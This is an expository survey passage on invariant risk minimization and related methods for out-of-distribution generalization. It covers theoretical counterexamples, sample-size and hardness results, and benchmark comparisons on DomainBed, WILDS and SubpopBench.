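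The gain depends on the covariances differing between environments. In the example with means (1, 0) and (0, 1), all variances are 1 and the misleading projection has the same distribution within each class in both environments, so feature matching would also keep it. Like other forms of conditional matching, the method can also reject a cause of Y, such as X₁ in the running example.

### When the stable features determine the answer

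A different failure occurs when the stable features determine the answer completely. Suppose shape is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and background is usually +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a different frequency in each environment. The score

shape + 0.5 × background

has the correct sign for every training image, whatever the background. The probability of "cow" given this score is therefore the same in all environments, and the score is as invariant as shape alone. Neither the invariance condition nor the training error distinguishes the two. But if a new environment has backgrounds three times as strong, a cow on the wrong background gets a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and is misclassified.

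*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) addresses this case by adding an information bottleneck, a constraint that favors the representation with the lowest entropy among those that are invariant and accurate enough. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a value. With equally many cows and camels, shape takes 1 bit. If the background matches the animal 85% of the time, the combined score has four possible values and takes 1.61 bits, so the bottleneck selects shape.

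"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that adding an information bottleneck constraint to invariance corrects important failures in linear classification when the stable features contain all the information about the label, and keeps IRM's existing guarantees when they do not. The added constraint does not solve the problem of having too few environments in the Gaussian example. The misleading projection there adds real information about the label in training, so requiring the highest training accuracy also requires using the projection.

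### Nonlinear representations

With linear features, each new environment reduces the number of misleading solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped the same would hold for nonlinear features, but could not state a suitable condition on the diversity of environments and prove that it usually holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this hope is mistaken, and support their argument with a predictor that is invariant on nearly all of the training data and nowhere else.

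The construction relies on the fact that almost all points drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean. With 1,000 varying features of variance 1, that distance is about 32 units from the mean for each class and environment. Balls of radius 39 around these means contain all but at most 3 in 100 trillion training points. The representation outputs only the stable features inside the balls and all features outside them, where the classifier is the one ERM would choose.

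On the training data, this predictor is practically identical to the best stable predictor. In a new environment whose means are 32 units from all the training means, points typically lie about 45 units from each training mean. This is outside every ball, so nearly all of them get the ERM prediction. If the varying features are also reversed strongly enough, the error rate is at least about 97.5% by the theorem.

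The flaw adds little to the IRM penalty, which shrinks with the square of the share of training points outside the balls. Any reduction in risk from using all the features there shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to that share. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that, with enough dimensions, the objective will often favor the flawed predictor over the invariant one. Their corollaries extend the argument to alternatives such as the variance penalty on risks.

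The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. A realistic dataset would contain no points outside the balls, so the data neither favor nor penalize learning this switch. The network's behavior far from the training data then depends on its architecture and training procedure, as with the blue digits discussed earlier. Rosenfeld and colleagues' claim that IRM "fundamentally does not improve over ERM" in this setting is therefore stronger than the proof supports. The proof does show that low risk and a low penalty can't guarantee that a nonlinear predictor will work in distant environments, however large the training set.

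### The two-bit problem

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that invariant risk minimization can fail even without many dimensions or distant environments. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its color, and the label is +1 or −1. The shape bit differs from the label with probability α in every environment, while the color bit differs from it with probability β, which varies across environments. The original Colored MNIST experiment corresponds to α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in the training environments.

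Their counterexample has α = 0.1 and training environments with β = 0.2 and 0.25, so shape is now the better predictor. They compare ERM, full IRM and a version of IRM with the classifier fixed at 1, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows. The table shows each method's output when the shape indicates +1, and its loss, which is half the average squared error:

| Method | Output if color agrees | Output if color disagrees | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
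|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with fixed classifier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The version with the fixed classifier depends on color more than ERM does, and its loss is higher than ERM's when the colors reverse. All three trained predictors still have the same sign as the shape, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. In this idealized problem, the higher loss comes from how confident the predictions are.

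This happens because the fixed classifier tests only whether rescaling all outputs by a common factor would help. In the environment with β = 0.2, the correct average of the label is 0.946 when shape and color agree and 0.385 when they don't. The outputs of 0.96 and 0.29 are therefore slightly too high in the common case and too low in the rare one. These errors cancel exactly when averaged, so no common factor improves the loss. Full IRM rejects this predictor because it checks each output value separately, and the correct averages change with β.

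More environments do not help. Let a be the output when color agrees and b the output when it disagrees. The condition for α = 0.1 is

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Both sides are linear in β, so any solution that works for two values of β works for all. Two of the four solutions are the expected ones, a = b = 0 and a = b = 0.8. The other two satisfy a + b = 1.25, and one of these is the predictor in the table. Kamath and colleagues report that the method selects this predictor for any set of training environments with β below 0.28, however many there are.

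Solving the same equations for other values of α shows that the extra solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146 (or, by symmetry, above 0.854). Colored MNIST flips 25% of the labels (α = 0.25), so it avoids this failure under squared loss. Its success therefore depends partly on a noise rate that was not chosen to prevent the failure. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss at α = 0.05.

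Neural networks showed a milder version of the problem. Kamath and colleagues trained them on images, using 100 randomly chosen settings. On the original task, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the counterexample, the two were about equal, although in theory IRMv1 should have done worse. ERM's advantage was clearer when the network processed shape and color separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

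### What full IRM can and cannot identify

Full IRM passes the two-bit test, and Kamath and colleagues study when it succeeds more generally. They let a parameter θ determine the distribution in each environment, as β does here. If the probabilities are only continuous in θ, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the relation between features and answer can change outside the training range. If the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. If the sets of inputs and answers are also finite, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify all the invariant predictors. The proof for the version with a fixed classifier requires a whole region of training environments.

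Knowing every invariant predictor isn't enough to tell which will perform best in new environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two invariant predictors, 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂, which cannot be combined into a better one. 0.3X₁ always has a loss of 0.47, while 0.3X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, because X₂ is more often zero, and so less informative, when θ is large. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects 0.3X₂, whose loss rises to 0.50 as θ approaches its upper limit of 1/3. The harm is small in this example, but it can't be detected from any set of training environments with negative θ.

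### Pareto IRM

In the counterexample, the flawed predictor has unequal losses in the two training environments, while the shape predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to repair IRMv1. It adds the variance of the losses across environments as a second penalty and proves that, for any α in the two-bit problem, the combined conditions accept exactly the predictors that full IRM accepts.

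They also show why tuning λ could not solve the problem. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making another worse. With only the average risk and the IRMv1 penalty as objectives, the shape predictor is not Pareto optimal, because the flawed predictor has the same zero penalty and a lower risk. No weighting of the two objectives can therefore select the shape predictor. Adding the variance of the risks as a third objective makes the shape predictor Pareto optimal.

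Three objectives are harder to balance than two, so Chen and colleagues replace the fixed weights with an optimizer that adjusts them during training. The model first trains by ERM. The optimizer then reduces all three objectives in line with stated preferences, typically 1 for the risk, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the variance. The table shows test accuracy in percent on Colored MNIST and on a version based on the counterexample:

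| Method | Colored MNIST | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| Variance of risks | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| Pareto IRM | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| Ceiling without color | 75 | 90 |

Pareto IRM improves on IRMv1 by about 7 points in the counterexample, but the variance penalty alone achieves 6 of them. The remaining difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

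The repair also depends on equal noise in all environments. In the running example, where the noise varies, the IRMv1 penalty is zero only for Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = 0, but the risks are equal only for Ŷ = X₂. No linear predictor meets both conditions, so the preferences determine which one is violated.

### Sampling error and the amount of data

All these results assume that the learner knows each environment's distribution exactly, but real datasets only approximate it. Kamath and colleagues show that the exact invariance constraint is very sensitive to small errors in that approximation. With α = 0.25 and β equal to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three environments, both full IRM and the version with a fixed classifier recover the shape predictor. They then change the (α, β) pairs slightly, as sampling might, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). With these values, the version with a fixed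 classifier selects the predictor that always outputs 0, because no useful predictor meets the constraint exactly in all three environments.

IRMv1 avoids this if λ is finite, because small violations then add only a small penalty. But if λ is too large for the dataset, IRMv1 again produces the zero predictor, and if λ is too small, it reduces to ERM. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ should increase with the amount of data, but they don't specify the rate.

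Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, estimate how much data IRM needs if it accepts every predictor whose average penalty is at most ε. They find that ERM and IRM approach the same solution under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between the whole input and Y does not. If some inputs are effects of Y, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data, while IRM can approach the invariant predictor.

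For a finite set of |H| candidate predictors, a risk within ν of the best and a failure probability δ, their sufficient sample sizes are:

| Problem | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | (8L²/ν²) ln(2\|H\|/δ) | the larger of (8L²/ν²) ln(4\|H\|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) ln(2/δ) |
| Effects or hidden causes | does not reach the invariant predictor | (16L′⁴/ε²) ln(2\|H\|/δ) |

L and L′ are upper limits on the loss and on its derivative with respect to the classifier w. Suppose both are 1, there are a million candidates, δ is 0.05 and ν is 0.1. Under covariate shift, ERM needs about 14,000 examples. IRM needs about 14,600 if ε is 0.1, but about 590,000 if ε is 0.01. Ahuja and colleagues' conclusion that neither method has a clear advantage therefore holds only if ε is not too small.

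For the harder kind of problem, IRM needs at most about 28,000 examples at ε = 0.1 and 2.8 million at ε = 0.01, though the true requirements may be much lower. The distance from the invariant predictor is at most proportional to √ε, so halving the limit on that distance raises the bound on examples 16-fold. The theorem also requires many environments, on the order of nᵖ for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p, or about 1,000 for ten inputs and a cubic polynomial.

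### Fitting the training data exactly

Large networks can fit every training example, and the penalties then lose their effect, as Krueger and colleagues observed on Colored MNIST. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study this problem in a simple linear setting with one stable feature, one spurious feature and many dimensions of noise. They define invariance as equal error rates across environments. They prove that any learning rule that fits all the training data with some margin, however small, violates this invariance, so changing the penalty or its timing cannot help as long as the model still fits the data this way.

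This differs from ordinary prediction, where models that fit noisy training data perfectly often do well on new data from the same source. A model can fit the examples from a small environment by using noise peculiar to each one, which doesn't help on new examples.

Wald and colleagues' remedy is to split the data. Their algorithm fits a classifier to each environment on one part, then uses the other part to find a combination of these classifiers that satisfies the invariance condition. The classifiers weren't trained on the second part, so it still reveals differences between environments. The final model doesn't fit all the training data, and they prove that it is invariant in their setting. Sagawa and colleagues similarly found that group DRO, a worst-group training method, needs strong regularization or early stopping.

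### Randomly drawn environments

IRM's guarantees cover every environment that an allowed intervention could produce, which is one reason they require so many training environments. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) seek a weaker guarantee in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* They assume that the training domains are random draws from a family and look for a model that performs reasonably well across that family.

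Their answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is roughly the largest number of domains for which the available models can produce every pattern of success and failure. Two hospitals are shattered, for example, if one model does well only on the first, another only on the second, a third on both, and a fourth on neither. A class of models that can shatter many domains needs many of them in training, because success on the training domains is weak evidence of success on the rest. Dwork and colleagues prove that this dimension determines the number of domains required. They also relate it to the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, and show that every class learnable in the ordinary setting is learnable in theirs.

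This result is more encouraging than Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold because it concerns an easier problem. If hospitals in the family almost never have μ_e = (−1, −1), a model may fail at those hospitals without affecting the guarantee much. The guarantee does not cover interventions outside the family.

In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on a few domains approaches the invariant predictor if the shift among them is large enough, according to a later summary in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026). In the running example, adding the environment with X₂ fixed at 100 moved ERM toward the invariant predictor.

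However, their bounds would not cover this example as it stands, because they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure shift, and it is infinite if one domain contains values that have zero probability in another. The bounds therefore assume that the domains overlap, which Zheng calls a strong assumption for domain generalization. Even a large shift does not help if it leaves the spurious relation unchanged.

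### Two claims about small samples

The two theories of 2025 and 2026 assume plenty of data from each domain. In a September 2026 preprint, Zheng claims that for ERM, the number of examples per domain should be at least a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the number of domains, E. With Zheng's illustrative constants and an error tolerance of 0.1, this gives 50 + 921/E, or about 142 examples from each of ten domains.

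The theorem behind the rule is false as stated. Its bound on the gap between one model trained on all the domains and the best separate model for each domain shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but the gap itself may not. Suppose two hospitals assign opposite labels to identical X-rays. Each hospital's own rule makes no errors, but any single rule is wrong half the time on average, however many X-rays it learns from. The proof wrongly assumes that the shared model's average training loss is no higher than that of models fitted to each domain separately. If all domains share a best rule, the bound is true but trivial, because ERM's training loss is never higher than that rule's. The simplified formula also underestimates the number of examples its own bound requires, giving 142 per domain in the case above instead of about 275.

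A companion preprint from the same month, Zheng (2026), *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, recommends a strong penalty on the model's complexity when data are scarce. Its guarantees depend on stability, defined as the most that the training risk can change when one domain's data are replaced. The probability bound based on this measure is far too optimistic. Suppose a classifier is right half of the time and is tested on one patient from each of 100 hospitals. Replacing one patient changes the error rate by at most 0.01, so the theorem bounds the probability of an error rate of 55% or more by e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. The true probability is about 18%, the same as the chance of at least 55 heads in 100 coin flips. The theorem therefore doesn't support strong regularization for small samples, though it may still be good advice.

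Neither preprint analyzes the IRM penalty. The bounds in both also include a term for the distance between training and test domains, which more training data does not reduce. With losses between 0 and 1, this term alone exceeds 2 when the test domain does not overlap with the training domains, so the bounds would be uninformative in those cases even if the proofs were correct.

### Computational hardness

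Even with enough environments and unlimited data, finding the invariant predictor can take too much computation. Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the inputs, which for 30 inputs means about a billion regressions per environment. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Based Regularization* that deciding whether any nontrivial invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even when the relations are linear and there are only two environments. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time.

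ERM is much easier because it only requires fitting the best linear predictor to pooled data. Gu and colleagues infer that, without further assumptions about the data, finding causal relations is fundamentally harder than finding associations. IRMv1 still faces this difficulty even though it uses gradient descent. Each step takes little computation, but the method can get stuck because the objective isn't convex.

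Such hardness results concern the worst case, and real problems may be easier. Gu and colleagues also propose an estimator that is efficient in computing time and data under additional conditions. It is a form of distributionally robust optimization that allows for more uncertainty in spurious directions than in invariant ones. A single parameter moves its solution gradually from the most accurate predictor on the training data to the causal one, so a user can give up some accuracy for stability without finding an exactly invariant predictor.

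## What benchmark experiments have found

Large benchmark studies since 2020 have found that group DRO helps some known groups, but that IRM rarely beats ERM in new environments. These results only partly match what the methods' aims predict. If invariance methods work as intended, their advantage over ERM should be largest when the test data come from new environments. Group DRO's advantage should be largest when the test data contain more of a group that was rare in training.

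### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out to compare methods for unseen environments under identical conditions. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so it was hard to tell whether a method or its tuning deserved the credit. Their benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets:

- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, which show handwritten digits in misleading colors or at different angles
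- PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, in which the environments are styles of image, such as photographs and sketches
- VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs
- Terra Incognita, the camera-trap pictures collected by Beery and colleagues

In each run, one environment is the test set and the model trains on the others. For each method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they compared three such rules:

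- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra models, each without one of the training environments, and picks the settings that do best on the omitted environments. A final model with these settings then trains on all the training environments.
- Test-domain validation picks the model that does best on a sample from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, because it requires data from the test environment.

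The table shows test accuracy in percent from the 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which involved 58,000 trained models. The scores for individual datasets use training-domain validation. Group DRO treats each training environment as a group.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
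| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 33.3 |
| Average, training-domain validation | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 64.8 |
| Average, leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 62.7 |
| Average, oracle | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 67.9 |

IRM's average is below ERM's under all three model-selection rules. With training-domain validation, most of the gap comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 7 points lower than ERM, while on VLCS and Terra Incognita it was slightly ahead. The ranking is not very stable, though, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 preprint reported an oracle average of 69.2% for IRM and 68.9% for ERM.

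The published paper claims that none of the 13 alternatives it tested beats ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. Its results contradict this, because CORAL's average is 1.8 points above ERM's with leave-one-domain-out validation. But no improvement was statistically significant, and the paper recommends either ERM or CORAL.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. With data augmentation, replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy on the five non-digit datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. The paper reports a smaller gain of 3.7 points because its average includes the digit datasets, which used a different network. Some earlier methods had used the smaller network, which partly explains why a carefully tuned ERM beat their published results.

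### Why IRM looked like ERM on Colored MNIST

Although Colored MNIST was designed for IRM, the method scored only 52.0% on it with training-domain validation. With oracle model selection, IRM reached 67.7%, compared with 57.8% for ERM.

Each score averages three cases, one for each held-out environment. When the reversed-color environment is held out, a model that follows color is right 10% of the time. In the other two cases, the reversed environment is in the training data, so color is a poor predictor and even ERM should learn to use shape. A model that uses shape is right 75% of the time. The average is then (10 + 75 + 75)/3, or 53.3%, close to the scores of all four methods. A model that used shape in all three cases would score 75%.

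In the reversed-color case, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on held-out training data favors color, because a color rule is right 85% of the time on this data and a shape rule 75%. This is true even if some of IRM's 20 settings produced a model that uses shape.

Leave-one-domain-out validation does not solve the problem. With only three environments, holding out one for testing and one for validation leaves one for training, and IRM is the same as ERM on a single environment. Under this rule, ERM scored 36.7% and IRM 40.3%. The rule may favor settings under which the model learns nothing. If a model trains on one environment and its validation environment has the opposite color pattern, following color gives 10% or 20% accuracy, while guessing gives 50%. A model that guesses in two cases and follows color in the third would average (50 + 50 + 10)/3 = 36.7%, the same as ERM's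 score.

### The same comparison in 2026

Recent papers still include ERM and IRM as baselines, and the two still perform similarly. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the pretrained network frozen, so differences between methods come from the training objective rather than from how well each method adjusts the network. ERM and IRM both scored 62.2% on PACS. ERM scored 74.3% on VLCS and 56.5% on OfficeHome, while IRM scored 74.5% and 56.1%. The paper reports that its method improved the averages by about 2 to 4 points.

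In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM averaged 81.1% on PACS, compared with 83.8% for ERM and 83.5% for CORAL. IRM trailed ERM most on sketches, where it scored 71.1% and ERM scored 77.1%. The highest average was 87.3%, for GMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that changes the network's architecture.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) tests methods on four image environments and also reports accuracy for classes with few or no training examples. IRM averaged 79.1%, compared with 78.6% for ERM, 79.6% for CORAL and 77.9% for group DRO. The reported variation for IRM is zero in every column, which suggests a single run, so its half-point lead over ERM is weak evidence that it performs better. Group DRO had the lowest accuracy of the four methods in the worst test environment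 (70.0%), even though it minimizes the highest risk among the training environments.

### WILDS

Most DomainBed datasets test changes that few real applications would face, such as learning from photographs and then classifying cartoons. WILDS uses changes that occur in practice, and its datasets usually have many more environments. Koh and colleagues also checked that lower scores came from the shift and not from harder test data. On RxRx1, where the task is to identify genetic changes from pictures of cells, ERM reached 29.9% accuracy on new experimental batches and 39.8% when the training data included some images from those batches, so a better model for them was possible.

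The table gives their test results, published in 2021. The measures differ between datasets, but higher is always better. The PovertyMap scores are correlations, and the other scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Test data | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals) | New cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | New hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
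| RxRx1 (cells) | New batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | New molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads) | New places and times | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments (abuse) | Known demographic groups | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW (land use) | New years, known regions | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap (wealth) | New countries, urban and rural areas | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
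| Amazon (reviews) | New users, worst tenth | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 (code) | New repositories, certain tokens | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Koh and colleagues ran IRM on four tasks with only new environments, where it scored 6 to 22 points below ERM and also below group DRO. The gap on Camelyon17 could be chance, because results there varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, but the other three gaps are too large for that. On CivilComments, which has only known groups, IRM beat ERM by 10 points and group DRO beat it by 14. IRM aims to extrapolate to new environments, so this pattern is the opposite of what one would expect. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of IRM and CORAL on CivilComments to an implementation that sampled minority groups more often, not to invariance.

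Koh and colleagues used validation data from separate environments to choose settings, such as cameras used for neither training nor testing, so training-domain validation cannot explain these results. They found that this worked at least as well as validation on the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the reverse on DomainBed. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of environments may explain the difference, since DomainBed has only a few and they can differ greatly.

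Small environments may have hurt IRM on the molecule task. The dataset has 437,929 molecules and 120,084 scaffolds (the core structures that define its environments), an average of fewer than four molecules per scaffold. A penalty estimated from so few examples is very noisy. But IRM did worst on RxRx1, which has about 2,500 images per environment, so small environments cannot be the full explanation.

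Koh and colleagues also investigated datasets that they left out of the benchmark because the shift did not reduce accuracy much. In records of police stops in New York, a model performed very differently across racial groups and locations. Training separate models for the groups and locations with the worst results did not help, and those groups made up most of the data. The differences probably arose because the data were noisier for some groups, which neither invariance nor reweighting can fix.

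### SubpopBench

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, studied worst-group accuracy more broadly. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, and they trained more than 10,000 models. They distinguish four basic kinds of shift:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the answer in training but not in the test.
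- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are rare in training.
- Class imbalance: some answers are rare in training.
- Attribute generalization: some values of an attribute are absent from training.

Attribute generalization requires extrapolation because no mixture of the training groups contains the missing attribute value. A dataset can involve several of these shifts at once.

Their main comparison assumes that neither the training data nor the validation data have attribute labels. Group DRO and DFR (last-layer retraining) then use the classes as groups. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent for some of the datasets, and the average for all 12:

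| Dataset | Shifts | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (X-rays) | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays) | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 50.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| MultiNLI (sentences) | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| NICO++ (photographs) | Both imbalances, attribute generalization | 35.0 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
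| ImageNetBG (photographs) | Attribute generalization | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 |
| Living17 (photographs) | Attribute generalization | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
| Average of all 12 | | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with the other two shifts. CheXpert alone accounts for about 60% of group DRO's average gain over ERM, and sampling the two classes equally often did about as well as group DRO on that dataset (74.3%). On the three datasets that involve attribute generalization, neither group DRO nor DFR consistently improved on ERM.

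Further experiments suggest why last-layer retraining does well on some shifts. Yang and colleagues trained the feature extractor and the final classifier separately, with ordinary or balanced data for each. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance. It made no difference for attribute imbalance, but balancing the extractor's data raised it by 1.1 points there. Both kinds of balancing lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for attribute generalization.

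The main comparison omits IRM and CORAL because they need attribute labels in training. With these labels and models chosen by worst-group accuracy on the test set, IRM reached 74.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ERM and 78.6% for group DRO. IRM can therefore help with known groups too, though less than group DRO in this case.

Choosing a model was less of a problem than in earlier work. Idrissi and colleagues had found large losses when they chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues chose by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no attribute labels, and fell an average of 2.4 points short of the best possible choice, compared with 10.2 points when choosing by overall accuracy.

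They also warn against using worst-group accuracy as the only measure, because models that scored higher on it tended to have lower precision on their worst class. If a diagnostic model has low precision for a disease, many of the patients it flags don't have the disease.

### Shifts that leave spurious features useful

Group DRO's gains in these studies are mostly on known groups, as expected from its aim, but IRM shows no matching advantage in new environments. One explanation is that the benchmarks rarely test what IRM is designed to do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out in their preprint that, in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment probably changes the images without changing how they relate to the labels. If so, the whole image already satisfies invariant prediction, as discussed earlier, and there is no reason to expect IRM to beat ERM.

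Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* "Accuracy on the line" is the common finding that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the test distribution. They argue that most popular benchmarks show this pattern, and that such benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model relies on spurious correlations.

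In Colored MNIST, ignoring color improves test accuracy only if color is less reliable than shape in the test environment. Suppose several models each follow color on a share p of the images and shape on the rest. In training, color is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, so a model's accuracy is 75 + 10p percent. In a new environment where color is right 80% of the time and shape is still right 75%, accuracy is 75 + 5p percent. Color is spurious there too, since its reliability has changed, but the model that uses it most is still the most accurate. If color is right only 10% of the time, accuracy is 75 − 65p percent, and that model becomes the least accurate.

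This argument explains why IRM often fails to beat ERM, but not why it falls more than 20 points behind on RxRx1, where the penalty or the difficulty of optimizing it probably hurt its performance. If the shifts in WILDS represent those that hospitals and ecologists usually face, ERM may be the better choice for them, however poorly the benchmark tests invariance.

### Evaluation on a single test environment

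Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, argue that a badly chosen test environment can make a model look invariant when it is not. On Colored MNIST, a model that follows shape on 92% of images and color on the other 8% is right about 70% of the time in the standard test environment. A model that ignores color but misreads some digits can reach the same 70%. In an environment where color is right 90% of the time, the first model's accuracy rises to about 76%, while the second's stays at 70%. Zhang and colleagues therefore test each model in a range of environments. They also find that IRM and its variants work better with small training batches, so some earlier weak results may come from poor training.

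*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also recommends testing each trained model on several domains, but for a different reason. Researchers who test on only one may choose settings that happen to suit it, and the paper warns that information about the test data can leak this way even under DomainBed's rules. Settings are less likely to suit several test domains by chance.

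### Resistance to label noise

Qiao and Low suggest that the gains of invariance methods, where they occur, may come partly from resistance to label noise. They argue that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features. On Colored MNIST without flipped labels, a network could fit every training example using shape, but if it used color it would have to memorize the 15% of images whose color doesn't match their label. When 25% of labels are flipped, using shape leaves 25% of the examples to memorize and using color still leaves 15%, so color becomes the easier way to fit the data.

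In benchmark experiments, invariance methods were less prone to memorizing wrong labels, which helped on artificial data with spurious correlations. On real datasets, this resistance did not reliably make them more accurate than ERM. This explanation fits the finding by Creager and colleagues that ERM learned shape on its own when only 5% of labels were flipped. It also suggests that Colored MNIST overstates what IRM can gain on data with cleaner labels.

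### Causal features in real data

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) question the more basic premise that models using only causal features generalize better. They assembled 16 prediction tasks from tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education, each with several domains. For every task, they compared models trained only on features that plausibly cause the outcome with models trained on all features. The models with all features were more accurate in both the training domains and new ones. The drop in accuracy between the two was no smaller for the causal models. Methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

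Nobody knows the true causes in such data, and important ones may be missing from the tables. This limits the study as a test of the theory, but anyone who applies the theory to real data faces the same problem. The results don't contradict the theorems, which concern the worst case over all allowed interventions. In the running example, relying on an effect of Y did serious harm only under an intervention on X₂, and the tables Nastl and Hardt studied apparently contain few such shifts.

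### Fairness at a new hospital

Medical imaging combines both aims, because a model should work equally well for every group of patients, including at hospitals outside its training data. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yang, Zhang, Gichoya and colleagues tested this on models that detect disease in X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. They found that the models use demographic information, such as race and age, as a shortcut.

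Correcting for these shortcuts made models fairer on new patients from the original source while keeping overall performance high. This fairness often did not carry over to other sites, possibly because the patients within each group, or the equipment, differ between hospitals.

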